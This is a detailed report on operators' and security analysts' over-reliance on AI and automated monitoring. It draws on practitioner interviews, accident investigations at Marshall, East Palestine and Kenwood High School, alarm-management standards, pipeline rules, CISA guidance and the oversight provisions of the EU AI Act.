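For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Seven were analysts, and the others were security engineers, managers, heads of security and red teamers, who test defences by attacking them. All had experience with language models, and most worked in Western Europe. In each interview, which lasted about 80 minutes, participants drew an ideal workflow and then argued against it.

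Participants were happiest to hand over language tasks to models. They used them to draft incident reports, summarise news of threats, turn plain-language questions into database searches and explain logs from unfamiliar equipment. One company had built an assistant to train new staff. Most participants rejected models for core security decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms," said one red teamer. Many also found that general-purpose models lacked information about local conditions. For example, one manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft.

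The security staff interviewed disagreed most about automatic responses. One analyst thought them too risky, while another argued that delay was worse, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly blocked account the next day. The head of security at a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated part of the triage of alerts about accounts that log in from two distant places within an impossibly short time, believing that the volume of alerts left no choice.

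Over-reliance received the highest ratings of the five risks that the researchers presented, above invented information and data leaks. A security manager said it might develop when people use a model every day and it works, "so at one point, they skip the review, because it's easier, right?" The manager said they would then skip it again, until the model was making more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing.

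This was a prediction, and Thurner and colleagues separate such predictions from what participants had seen. But a few participants admitted that they did not always verify a model's output themselves. Their reasons included time pressure, exhaustion, growing familiarity and how persuasively models present wrong answers. Some also thought that people feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine.

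The prediction fits the attention account of how people stop checking a reliable assistant, and real attacks may be too rare to interrupt the habit. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large security operation where about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. At that rate, an analyst who closed 50 alerts a day without looking would close one linked to a real attack about once every 200 working days.

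Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, analysed what security practitioners write about language models on Reddit. Banstola and colleagues summarise that study and a separate set of interviews as showing that practitioners make substantial use of the models but worry about reliability, checking and leaks. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) concludes from earlier research that practitioners see AI as an aid to analysts, not an autonomous replacement.

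### The missing voice of control-room operators

Researchers have interviewed security practitioners at length about their assistants, but not the operators at Port Arthur and Northumbrian Water. The articles about Port Arthur in Control Global and Oil & Gas Journal cite an engineer, a general manager and the supplier. Northumbrian Water and Softwire quote a product manager, the head of the control centre and a Softwire director. These people may represent operators' views fairly, but they chose, sold or manage the software.

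Their reports are mostly favourable. Robert said that involving operators and supervisors early was essential, because their experience shaped what the software showed. The head of Northumbrian Water's control centre sees potential to reduce alarm fatigue and improve decisions. Both claims are reasonable, but neither is about whether operators worry about losing skill or taking the blame.

The industrial and security accounts differ on how assistants relate to skill. Honeywell wants to give people two years into their careers access to insights that used to take 20 years to acquire. A related Honeywell tool at Port Arthur shows how operators handled the same alarm before. This should help newcomers, who according to Robert often struggle to recognise situations they have never met. Some security practitioners, however, argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes. If they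 are right, the people who gain most from an assistant are also the least able to tell when to ignore it. One analyst feared a generation that could not work without the software, and compared the loss to forgetting how to read a paper map.

The two views are compatible if newcomers learn from the advice. Operators may become skilled sooner if they read how a veteran handled a pressure dip and work out why, but probably not if they only carry out the listed steps. A refinery could find out which is happening by giving newer operators simulator exercises without the software every few months.

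One head of security asked whether the analyst, the manager, the head of security or the vendor would answer for a model's mistake, and expected customers to have no patience with the question. At the university the answer was clear, because analysts signed each report. It is less clear when a water operator sends a crew where the software recommends and a main bursts elsewhere, because the operator made the decision but the software had ranked the alarms.

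### What people said and what they did

Interviews show what people believe and are willing to admit. Records show what they did, but not why. Comparing the two is useful as long as one remembers that they come from different teams:

| Subject | What practitioners said in interviews | What analysts did at work |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | Most would not let a model make core security decisions. | At eSentire, 4% of queries asked for a verdict. At the university, analysts filed the Companion's verdict on 67% of tickets. |
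| Caution | A majority wanted models to lean towards false alarms. | University analysts closed as harmless 26 of the 40 tickets that the Companion had marked uncertain. |
| Checking | Most described human review as necessary, and a few admitted to skipping it. | University analysts added their own screenshots to 51 of 108 reports and sent follow-up messages on 17 tickets. |

The row on caution matters most for designers. The usual reason practitioners give for sensitive alarms is that a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm, but in the drone experiment people complied less with an aid that was prone to false alarms. The university analysts were probably right to overrule most of the Companion's doubts, but the habit could lead them to dismiss a justified one.

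The interviewees' practice often differed from their advice. Nearly all recommended letting models consult the organisation's own documents to reduce errors, but only one reported doing it. Many called private hosting an easy protection against data leaks, yet 19 of the 25 worked with commercial cloud models in their security teams. Participants may also check less carefully than they said, as Thurner and colleagues warn.

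Usage logs avoid that problem, but they cannot by themselves show over-reliance. Suppose an assistant is right in 95 of 100 investigations, and two analysts each accept 95 of its answers. The first accepts the 95 right answers and rejects the 5 wrong ones. The second accepts all 5 wrong answers and 90 right ones, and rejects the other 5 right ones. Both logs show 95 per cent acceptance, although only the first analyst caught the errors. Rising use does not establish over-reliance either, since people would also use an assistant more if it had improved or if they had learned which tasks it does well.

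To tell these analysts apart, someone has to establish the true cause in each case without relying on the assistant's report or the analyst's decision. To demonstrate automation bias, the log would also need to record which readings the analyst could have opened and which they did open, including any in other programs. Some checks leave no trace, such as a phone call to the owner of a machine or a glance at a wall display, so a log can also make it seem that a careful operator did not check.

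The university team kept the drafts, look-ups and final reports for the same tickets, which is part of what such a study needs. To learn whether analysts were right to agree with the Companion on the 38 tickets it had cleared, the team could have a second analyst reinvestigate a sample of them without seeing its output.

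## Accident investigations: warnings that people received and misread

After a serious accident, investigators establish the true cause and can compare it with what people saw and said at the time. Nobody reinvestigated the university's security tickets in this way. The pipeline rupture at Marshall and the derailment at East Palestine both involved conventional automation, which used a mathematical model at Marshall and fixed temperature limits at East Palestine. The false gun alert in Baltimore County came from AI software that recognises objects in camera images, not from an assistant that proposes causes.

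### Seventeen hours at Marshall

On the evening of 25 July 2010, Enbridge's Line 6B crude-oil pipeline ruptured in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan. Staff at the company's control centre in Edmonton, Canada, did not recognise the rupture for more than 17 hours and restarted the line twice. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), puts the spill at 843,444 gallons, about 3.2 million litres. Staff pumped 81 per cent of that into the broken pipe during the two restarts.

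Enbridge's leak-detection software used a model of the pipeline to predict flow and pressure, and compared the predictions with meter readings. When the two differed by too much, it raised an alarm labelled "5-minute", "20-minute" or "2-hour", with the shortest time indicating the largest leak.

Staff blamed these alarms on column separation, a bubble of vapour that forms, often on high ground, where the pressure in a pipe is too low to keep the oil liquid. Oil pumped into the pipe then fills the gap instead of coming out at the far end, so deliveries fall short, as they would with a leak. The usual remedy is to pump in more oil until the pressure recovers, but if the pipe is broken, this makes the spill worse. A large leak also leaves a gap in the oil, which the software also reports as column separation. The staff had therefore probably identified a real gap but mistaken its cause.

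The rupture happened while an operator was stopping the pumps at the start of a planned ten-hour shutdown. All times are Eastern:

| Time | What the system showed | How staff read it | What could have corrected them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5:58 to 6:05 p.m. | Pressure alarms at the Marshall pumping station, then a 5-minute leak alarm | The operator blamed the shutdown, and a leak-detection analyst blamed column separation. | The pressure record, with a sudden drop to zero |
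| 4:04 to 5:03 a.m. | Repeated leak alarms, and no more than 3 psi at Marshall's outlet | A second analyst also named column separation, and staff kept pumping. | The deliveries: 71,062 gallons had arrived, while oil was going in at 396,000 gallons an hour. |
| 6:35 a.m. | The same shortfall, with the line stopped | The analyst called the alarm "false", and a supervisor approved another start. | The elevation profile, which is nearly flat around Marshall |
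| 7:20 to 7:52 a.m. | More leak alarms, and no more than 4 psi | Staff still assumed column separation. | The operator at the receiving terminal, who had said it might be a leak |
| 10:16 a.m. | The pressure drop, which a new operator had found in the records | A regional manager doubted that there was a rupture because nobody had phoned. | Someone walking along the pipe |

Just before the rupture, the pressure at Marshall had reached 486 psi. At 11:17 a.m. a gas company worker phoned to report oil in a creek, and Enbridge began closing valves within a minute.

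The first alarm cleared within minutes, which reassured the operators. But leak alarms always cleared after a shutdown, because the software measured differences in flow and the flow had stopped. The night shift's lead said that nobody mentioned the alarm at the handover, and Enbridge did not require written handover records.

#### The analyst's explanation

Enbridge had created the analyst's job in 2008. The analyst belonged to the information technology department, had no authority over the operators, and was responsible for judging whether the leak-detection software was working correctly. The analysts' instructions for this situation were to report that the software indicated column separation, that it was unreliable in that condition, and that the operator had to decide whether to start the line. The control room's procedures, however, led staff to expect a verdict of "valid" or "false".

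On the 6:35 call, the analyst said "false" and explained that column separation makes the software unreliable. This explanation was about the software, but the supervisor and shift lead acted as though it ruled out a leak. The analyst later told investigators that checking the pressures for a leak was the operator's job, so each side could believe that the other had checked. The NTSB concluded that the analyst had become the team's leader in practice by supplying an explanation and a plan.

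The operator had doubts. During the first restart, he suggested that the line had drained during the shutdown, "or else I'm leaking. One of the two." After the second restart, he said, "Something about this feels wrong." He had the authority to stop the line for safety, but he had three and a half years' experience, whereas the analyst had spent more than 20 years as an operator.

The software's set-up also had a fault. Closed valves at another station had cut the software off from some live pressure readings, which the analyst noticed and corrected during the first restart. The fault probably made the wrong conclusion more convincing, because it was a real reason to distrust the software.

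#### The ten-minute limit

Enbridge had a rule for this situation because it had made the same mistake in 1991. Staff in Edmonton attributed signs of a rupture in Minnesota to column separation and faulty instruments, and pumped oil into the broken line for more than an hour. Afterwards the company required operators to shut down a line if they could not explain abnormal readings within ten minutes. The procedure for suspected column separation had the same limit, so it applied even when operators thought they had an explanation.

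At Marshall, staff ran the line for about an hour and then for half an hour. During the first restart, a shift lead used a draft procedure that started the ten-minute limit only after the estimated time needed to refill the pipe, which the shift lead put at 20 minutes. One operator told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding the limit. In practice, a plausible explanation seems to have been enough for staff to keep pumping.

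Other evidence in the control room could have helped operators distinguish a leak from column separation. The ground rises by about 30 feet overall between Marshall and the next station. In the year before the accident, Enbridge had attributed only three leak alarms on Line 6B to column separation, none of them near Marshall. Another procedure required operators to treat a shortfall of more than 10 per cent in deliveries as a confirmed leak. According to the NTSB, the operators did not consult the elevations, the pressure history or the old alarm logs before accepting the analysts' explanation. The morning operator did check the pressure history and found the drop.

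The regional manager's reasoning about phone calls resembles the error that AI agents made in ALERT-BENCH when they closed alerts because a search had found nothing. Enbridge's control-room staff, however, had not searched or asked anyone near Marshall. Residents had been calling the local emergency number about a strong smell since 9:25 the previous evening. Firefighters had looked for a gas leak and found none, and neither they nor the emergency dispatchers contacted Enbridge.

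#### A person in the assistant's place

At Marshall, the software raised correct alarms and people discounted them, putting too much trust in a person's interpretation. This makes the case a poor example of automation bias, but it is still relevant to monitoring assistants because naming a likely cause is now the assistant's job. Industry guidance from 2007, which the NTSB quotes, already called automatic evaluation of an alarm's cause a "desirable" feature.

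A model trained on Enbridge's past alarms might well have made the same mistake, because its training data would have contained many column separations and hardly any ruptures. It could also have shown operators the flat terrain and the missing oil within seconds, if its designers had made it display evidence against the cause it rated most likely. An operator who asks an assistant whether an alarm is false needs to know whether the answer concerns the sensor, the software or the pipe.

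### A burning bearing ranked as noncritical

At Marshall the people on duty saw the alarms. On 3 February 2023, the most useful warning about a Norfolk Southern freight train went to a remote desk, where the only analyst missed it. An overheated wheel bearing burned through an axle, and 38 cars derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, 11 of them carrying hazardous materials. In its illustrated digest, NTSB's *Norfolk Southern Railway Derailment and Subsequent Hazardous Materials Release* gives the readings from the last three trackside detectors, which measure how much hotter a bearing is than the surrounding air:

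| Detector | Time | Bearing above air temperature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebring | 7:37 p.m. | 38°F (21°C) | No alert |
| Salem | 8:13 p.m. | 103°F (57°C) | Noncritical alert to the remote desk |
| East Palestine | About 8:52 p.m. | 253°F (141°C) | Critical alarm to the train crew |

The engineer began to slow the train after the critical alarm, but it derailed at about 8:54.

The desk in Atlanta handled noncritical alerts from detectors across the whole railway. PBS reports that the one analyst on duty was working from home without formal breaks for meals or the toilet. The analyst was busy with higher-priority alerts and did not notice the one from Salem.

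The NTSB found that noticing the alert would not have prevented the derailment. The railway's rules required the analyst to respond to a single noncritical reading by watching the train's next readings. The next detector was the one at East Palestine, so an analyst who noticed the alert would still have waited for the same alarm that the crew received.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report HQ-2023-1813* (2024) lists the desk's procedures and staffing as possible contributing factors. For this train, the procedures must have mattered more. Norfolk Southern has since put two people on duty, which should help with missed alerts but would have changed nothing that night under the old rules.

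The ranking was misleading because heat inside a bearing can take 30 to 60 minutes to reach the outer surface, where the detector measures it. A surveillance camera at Salem photographed fire near the bearing at about the time the system classed it as noncritical. The digest does not describe any link between the cameras and the alerts. If the analyst had seen that picture beside the temperature, they would have had a strong reason to call the crew at once, whatever the reading was.

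The ranking also did not use all the information in the temperatures. The bearing had warmed by 65°F between Sebring and Salem, while the bearing at the other end of the axle was only 20°F above the air temperature at both Sebring and East Palestine. An anomaly flag based on the rate of warming, or on the difference between the two bearings, might have ranked the Salem reading higher. The value of such a rule depends on how many healthy bearings show similar patterns, since every false flag could stop a train.

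After the derailment, the six largest railways agreed to stop any train with a bearing more than 170°F above the air temperature and to place detectors an average of 15 miles apart. Fortune (2024) doubts that either measure would have changed the outcome. The Salem reading was far below 170°F, and the gaps between the three detectors, about 11 and 19 miles, already averaged 15. An extra detector halfway along the longer gap might have helped. If the reading rose steadily, it would have been about 178°F there, roughly 20 minutes before the derailment. But a bearing can go from below the alarm level to seizing in less than a minute, so assuming a steady rise may overstate what the extra detector would have read.

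AI products that rank anomalies could recreate this arrangement, even if their statistics are better. An operator may be responsible for hundreds of low-ranked flags but be allowed only to wait. Before buying such a product, a company should decide what operators may do when a low-ranked flag worries them, such as checking a camera or asking a crew to slow down. Otherwise the software's ranking is effectively final.

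### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Baltimore County's schools use Omnilert, software that searches camera images for guns. On 20 October 2025, it flagged Taki Allen, an unarmed 16-year-old student who had a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School. The schools' human reviewers caught the mistake within two minutes, but armed police still came. Tsui and Sottile reported for CNN, in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, that police handcuffed and searched him.

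Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence of events. The software issued the alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a reviewer from the county police had examined the image and cancelled the alert. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer (the police officer assigned to the school), who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

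The principal had received the original alert as a text message. Under the schools' procedure, principals receive alerts only to keep them informed, and the safety office decides whether to call the police. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated the following month, and the Baltimore Banner describes the findings. The principal had opened the link, paused the video and enlarged the image of the student's hand. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone in this way could cause someone to overlook the text that cancelled the alert. The principal noticed that text only after police had cleared the school grounds.

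The principal therefore looked closely at the evidence instead of accepting the AI's output blindly. Most designs against over-reliance try to encourage this, but here it may have kept the principal from seeing that people better placed to judge the alert had already rejected it. The alert and its cancellation were separate messages. If the link had opened a page with "cancelled" across the image, the correction would have been where the principal was looking.

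Cancelling the alert did not stop the patrol cars, although one of the three people who cancelled it was with the police department. The inspector general found that the school system loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. Footage described in WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* suggests that officers at the scene also doubted the alert.

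Fifteen people received the alert, five from the schools and ten from the police. The inspector general recommended reviewing the number of recipients, replacing the text messages with an app that shows everyone the same view, and training staff and police twice a year. Training could remind principals to call the safety office first, but the inspector general could not confirm that earlier in-person training had taken place, because investigators received no attendance logs. An app that displays the current status would depend less on what a principal remembers in an emergency.

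The schools could also hold back each alert until a reviewer has confirmed it. Omnilert has produced thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police, so almost all the alerts that people receive without review need no police response. But if the gun is real, the principal loses two minutes that they might have used to lock the doors.

Accounts still differ on what the software reacted to. A company spokesperson said that lighting and other image problems made the bag look like a gun. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position, angle and movement of the student's hand, not to the bag, and found no evidence of racial bias, a finding that Allen's grandfather disputes. Investigators could trace the Salem alert to a temperature and a limit, but an image classifier's mistake is harder to explain and therefore to prevent.

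A monitoring assistant in a plant could create the same kind of trouble if it sent its suggested cause to the operator and the maintenance crew at the same time. The operator might reject the suggestion within a minute, when the crew was already on its way to shut a valve. The rejection has to reach everyone who received the suggestion, including anyone told by phone.

### What accident reports leave out

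Readers of the Marshall timeline know that the pipe had broken, which the staff did not know at the time. This hindsight makes the relevant alarms stand out and the reasons for doubting them look weak. It is fairer to consider how much the evidence at each moment differed from that of an ordinary night. At 6:05 p.m. it differed little. A shutdown was under way, shutdowns often cause alarms, a specialist had explained this alarm, and it soon cleared. By 5 a.m., staff had pumped oil for an hour and most of it had not arrived, which makes the second restart much harder to defend than the first misreading.

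Leak alarms were also routine for Enbridge's analysts, who in 2010 received an average of 1.6 to 4.2 calls about them in each 12-hour shift, or about 1,200 to 3,100 a year. One analyst said that column separation accounted for three in five. If one call a year concerned a rupture, an analyst who always named a harmless cause would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But staff had not put any earlier alarms around Marshall down to column separation. They seem to have judged the alarm by what was common across the network, when the record for that location would have been a better guide.

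Selection is a more serious limit on what these reports can establish. The NTSB investigates accidents, so it publishes no equivalent account of cases where an analyst suspected a leak, stopped the line and was right, or where staff accepted the analyst's word and nothing went wrong. Accident reports alone can show how often operators deferred to the specialist before an accident, but not how often they deferred when an alarm ended well. If both rates were nine in ten, deference would not distinguish the two outcomes.

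The Kenwood case has the same problem, because news organisations covered the alert that led to handcuffs and not the thousands that didn't. Julian Jones, a county councilman, says the schools and the police gave him examples of Omnilert helping to prevent bad outcomes, but the joint statement that quotes him describes none of them. Neither the incident nor the statement shows how often a cancelled alert still reaches the police.

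An accident also does little to test the remedies that investigators recommend. NTSB recommended training control-room staff as teams, citing research from aviation and elsewhere. The evidence for team training is that research, since the rupture shows only that a team without such training failed once. The finding that an attentive analyst could not have saved the train at East Palestine is firmer, because it follows from the written rules and the position of the next detector.

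Alarm logs and recorded calls are less affected by hindsight than other evidence in a report because they were made before anyone knew the outcome. The operator's remark about a possible leak is therefore good evidence of what he was thinking. Interviews take place later, when people know what happened and may fear blame. The analyst's statement after the spill that checking for leaks was the operator's job may be sincere, but hindsight or fear of blame could have influenced it.

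Companies could correct for selection bias by also investigating alarms that ended well. A pipeline operator could draw 100 leak alarms at random from the past year and reconstruct what the system showed, who saw it, which cause they accepted and what they checked before accepting it. If staff had accepted a harmless cause without looking at the deliveries in 40 of the 100, the company would learn of the habit before a rupture.

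## Standards, law and official guidance on the operator's role

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can recommend changes after an accident but cannot order them. Lawmakers and regulators set binding requirements, and engineering associations add voluntary standards. Engineers wrote most of the existing rules to govern alarms, before software began to suggest causes or ask questions. The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but its requirements for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and they will leave out some monitoring assistants that one might expect them to cover.

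### Alarms, alerts and prompts

Designers of process plants mainly follow three documents on alarms: ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation (ISA); IEC 62682, its international counterpart; and EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that the fourth edition of EEMUA 191, released in December 2024, aligned its terms with those of the standards. All three documents are based on the principle that an alarm must require a response from the operator.

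Control systems make it easy to ignore this. Many let engineers set five or more alarms on a single measurement, such as high, very high, low, very low and changing too fast, according to Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect*. The remedy is "rationalization", in which people from operations, maintenance, safety and other departments check whether each alarm indicates an abnormal condition, whether the operator has to act, and whether another alarm duplicates it. The methanol tank's low-pressure alarm would pass easily. A separate low-flow alarm would be harder to justify if it always sounded at the same time and called for the same response.

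The standards also aim to keep the number of alarms within what a person can handle. ISA's *From alarm floods to highly protected status* mentions a target of below one to two alarms every ten minutes, and describes a chemical plant where operators had three or four pages of old alarms on the screen and had begun to ignore them. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* gives a target of 12 alarms an hour and a limit of 18 at which the plant should act. Its example plant averaged 16.5, which might not have worried anyone, but the alarms came in bursts and the rate was unacceptable for long periods. In IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation*, an alarm flood continues past its peak until the rate drops below five alarms in ten minutes.

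Whether these limits apply to an assistant depends on what its messages are. exida's *When is an alarm not an alarm* quotes the definition of an "alert" in ISA-18.2, which is a notice of an abnormal condition that needs assessment or action but does not meet the criteria for an alarm. EEMUA describes an alert as something the operator may need to deal with "when time allows". A "prompt" is another kind of message that is not an alarm. The assistant's messages about the tank could fall into any of these categories:

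| Message | Closest category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Nitrogen flow is too low for automatic mode", with the pump running | Alarm | The operator has only minutes to act. |
| "The flow meter has drifted slightly over three weeks" | Alert | Someone should look at it, but not immediately. |
| "Has anyone shut the nitrogen line?" | Prompt | The assistant is waiting for an answer. |
| "The primary supply has probably failed" | None | It explains an abnormal condition that the operator already knows about. |

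An anomaly flag is therefore an alarm under ISA-18.2 if the operator has to respond to it promptly, even if no reading has crossed a fixed limit. Most of an assistant's other output is not an alarm, and the standard gives little guidance on it. exida points out that ISA-18.2 defines alerts but contains no requirements or guidance for handling alerts or prompts.

A plant can get around these limits by classing the assistant's flags as alerts instead of alarms. Suppose a plant has 10 alarms an hour and installs the assistant with the middle threshold from the earlier example, which raises 105 flags a day, or about 4.4 an hour. If the flags count as alarms, the total is about 14.4 an hour, above the target of 12. If the plant calls them alerts, the official rate stays at 10, although the operator has just as much to read. Emerson lists prompts, reminders and alerts sent through the alarm system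 as a common cause of excessive alarm rates. Moving these messages to another screen lowers the measured rate, but it helps the operator only if the messages can wait. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) covers alarms that reach the operator through the control system, so a supplier could argue that it does not cover flags in a separate app.

Justifying flags one by one is also difficult, because a team cannot define the meaning and the operator's response in advance for every combination of readings that a learned model might flag, as it can for a low-pressure alarm. A plant could instead justify each type of flag. If a flag needs an answer within minutes, the plant could treat it as an alarm, write down the required response and include it in the alarm count.

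None of the three documents is a law. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) describes ISA-18.2 as good engineering practice that regulators and insurers recognise, and therefore as the minimum they expect. Siemens sells alarm software and has an interest in this view, but US workplace safety rules for highly hazardous chemicals do require companies to document that their equipment follows good engineering practice. A plant that ignored the standard would at least have to explain what it did instead.

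Compliance is fairly easy to test. An auditor can count alarms from the logs and ask to see the written response for each one. A technical report from ISA (2022) explains how to calculate the measures and where the targets come from. But a plant could meet every target even if its operators accepted whatever cause the assistant suggested, because the measures cover how many alarms arrive, not how operators interpret them.

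### The American rule for pipeline control rooms

Pipeline companies in the United States have less choice. The federal regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, published a control-room rule in December 2009. The rule appears in the federal pipeline regulations as section 195.446 for oil and other hazardous liquids and section 192.631 for gas. Companies did not yet have to comply when Enbridge's line ruptured near Marshall.

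Each month, a company must identify safety-related points in its monitoring system that have produced false alarms, had their alarms switched off, or run on manually entered values for long periods. At least once a year, it must also review how much activity it directs to each controller (the rule's word for an operator) and make sure controllers have enough time to analyse and react to alarms. This review covers general activity as well as alarms, so a company can't leave out an assistant's flags and questions on the grounds that they aren't alarms.

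The rule does not mention AI, but several of its other provisions would suit a control room with an assistant. Companies must record shift changes and specify what information controllers exchange at handover. They must train controllers to recognise abnormal conditions, using a simulator or a tabletop exercise, and each year they must test a communication plan for operating the pipeline manually. Amendments in 2017 required companies to train controllers together with the colleagues they work with and to define the role of anyone with authority to direct or overrule a controller. An assistant that suggests a cause has no such authority. The leak-detection analyst at Marshall had none either, but the team followed the analyst's explanation.

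The rule is binding, and companies must keep training records that inspectors can examine. Inspectors can easily use these records to check whether a drill took place, but will find it much harder to tell whether a controller would challenge a plausible explanation during a night shift, unless the company included a wrong explanation in the drill and recorded what the controller did.

### The December 2025 guidance for industrial plants

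Guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC covers the assistant itself, as AI used in operational technology (the equipment and software that control physical processes). The agencies state that the guidance is voluntary, and it creates no legal duties.

The agencies distinguish passive AI, which makes recommendations, from active AI, which influences control directly. A plant can review a passive system's recommendations through its existing process for approving changes. This works for a suggestion to service a pump next month, but there is no time for such a review while a tank is losing pressure. For active systems, the agencies warn that a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They advise adding points at which a person must intervene, triggered by a safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change in the state of the equipment. For example, an assistant might adjust the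 tank's nitrogen flow within a narrow range but have to stop and ask an operator if the pressure moved the wrong way.

The agencies expect that staff who rely heavily on AI may miss safety information that the AI misses, and may lose the ability to run equipment by hand. They recommend that staff keep practising manual skills. Staff who check the AI against other instruments also need to know what to do when its output is wrong. An operator who doubts the assistant needs a procedure for testing that doubt, such as checking whether the flow meter has stuck.

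The agencies are more cautious about explanations. They suggest that operators ask for clear documentation of how the AI reaches its outputs, but say it is an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for industrial plants. Their caution is reasonable, because written explanations led people in the fact-checking experiment to read less of the evidence.

The provisions on fallback are the most concrete. Plants should be able to return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control, and should set performance thresholds for doing so. Their emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Contracts with suppliers should specify when the customer can switch AI features off, and suppliers should tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice. The agencies also want plants to log the AI's decisions under an identity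 clearly distinct from any human user's. Otherwise, an investigator might not be able to tell whether the operator or the software had switched the nitrogen supply.

In their guidance, the agencies ask companies to compare the expected number of false positives with the base rate of real faults. This is the right comparison, but they set no acceptable rate of false positives. In a fictional assessment of AI for maintaining a generator, they limit data traffic to 80 per cent of the network's capacity but require only that erroneous alarms be "rare". The example measures success by downtime, maintenance costs and equipment effectiveness, which would show whether the product paid for itself but not whether staff still noticed its mistakes.

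### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Most of the duties in the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, concern "high-risk" AI systems. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. In the tank example, the software company would be the provider and the plant would be the deployer.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, monitor it for malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any situation, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.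 A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

The article also requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, their possible tendency to over-rely on the system. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this is the only psychological bias mentioned in the Act and, to their knowledge, the first in any EU law.

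Some of these duties are much easier for an inspector to test than others. An inspector can check for a stop button by pressing it, and could test whether operators interpret the output correctly by showing them cases with known answers. Awareness is a much weaker standard. The pilots in the simulated engine fire might all have agreed beforehand that automation can be wrong, and most would probably still have shut down the wrong engine. A provider could claim to have met the awareness duty with a sentence in the manual or a warning at the bottom of the screen, and the wording of the Act alone does not clearly rule this out.

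### Which assistants count as high-risk

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and a monitoring assistant can become one in two ways. It can be a safety component in critical infrastructure, meaning digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026), it can also be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one.

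The methanol tank's assistant would probably be neither. Chemical plants are not on the infrastructure list. One of the product laws covers pressure equipment, but only above half a bar over atmospheric pressure, and the tank operates close to atmospheric pressure. Another covers equipment for explosive atmospheres and might apply because methanol vapour is flammable, but only if the supplier sold the assistant as a safety component of that equipment.

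The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, would also exclude several other kinds of assistant. Software that serves only cybersecurity is not a safety component, which excludes assistants for security analysts. Software for managing trouble tickets in a data centre does not count either, so most tools for on-call engineers are probably excluded. The gas category does not cover oil pipelines or refineries, so software for a line like Enbridge's would not qualify as critical infrastructure. Even in a listed sector, the assistant's user must be an organisation that its government has formally identified as critical. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes all this as a narrow gateway.

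For the sectors that remain, the European Commission asks whether the AI directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Its examples are not easy to reconcile:

| System | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|
| AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes |
| Detection of anomalies in grid data, supporting decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Detection of anomalies in grid data, which an operator then checks | No |
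| Warnings of grid outages, on which the control centre can act | No |
| Prediction of maintenance needs on a gas pipeline, with independent safety systems | No |

The second and third rows could describe the same product. An assistant that flags unusual grid readings supports decisions about stability because an operator checks the flags. The European Commission also writes elsewhere in the draft that human involvement has no effect on whether a system's purpose is high-risk, and that providers can't avoid the category just by adding a person. Yet the exemption in the third row appears to rest partly on an operator being present.

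For the fourth row, the European Commission argues that a wrong warning creates no outage, that the operator only gains more options, and that the system is one precaution among several. This addresses false alarms but not missed ones. If operators have relied on the assistant for a year and stopped scanning the load displays themselves, its failure to warn them of a real fault could contribute to an outage. The argument about other precautions is stronger. At the tank, the low-pressure alarm would still sound if the assistant missed the falling flow, and under the draft, providers should consider such backups. Their protection depends on whether they leave the operator enough time.

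Since the draft appeared, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, has also redefined "safety component". A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects of user assistance" do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Describing an assistant as a convenience for the operator should therefore not exempt it if its failure could injure people.

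It is unsettled how this applies to an assistant that became important only because people stopped checking. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) will not settle the question conclusively, because they are not binding. They note that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The new dates

The rules for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason was to ensure companies have the necessary standards and guidelines before the requirements take effect.

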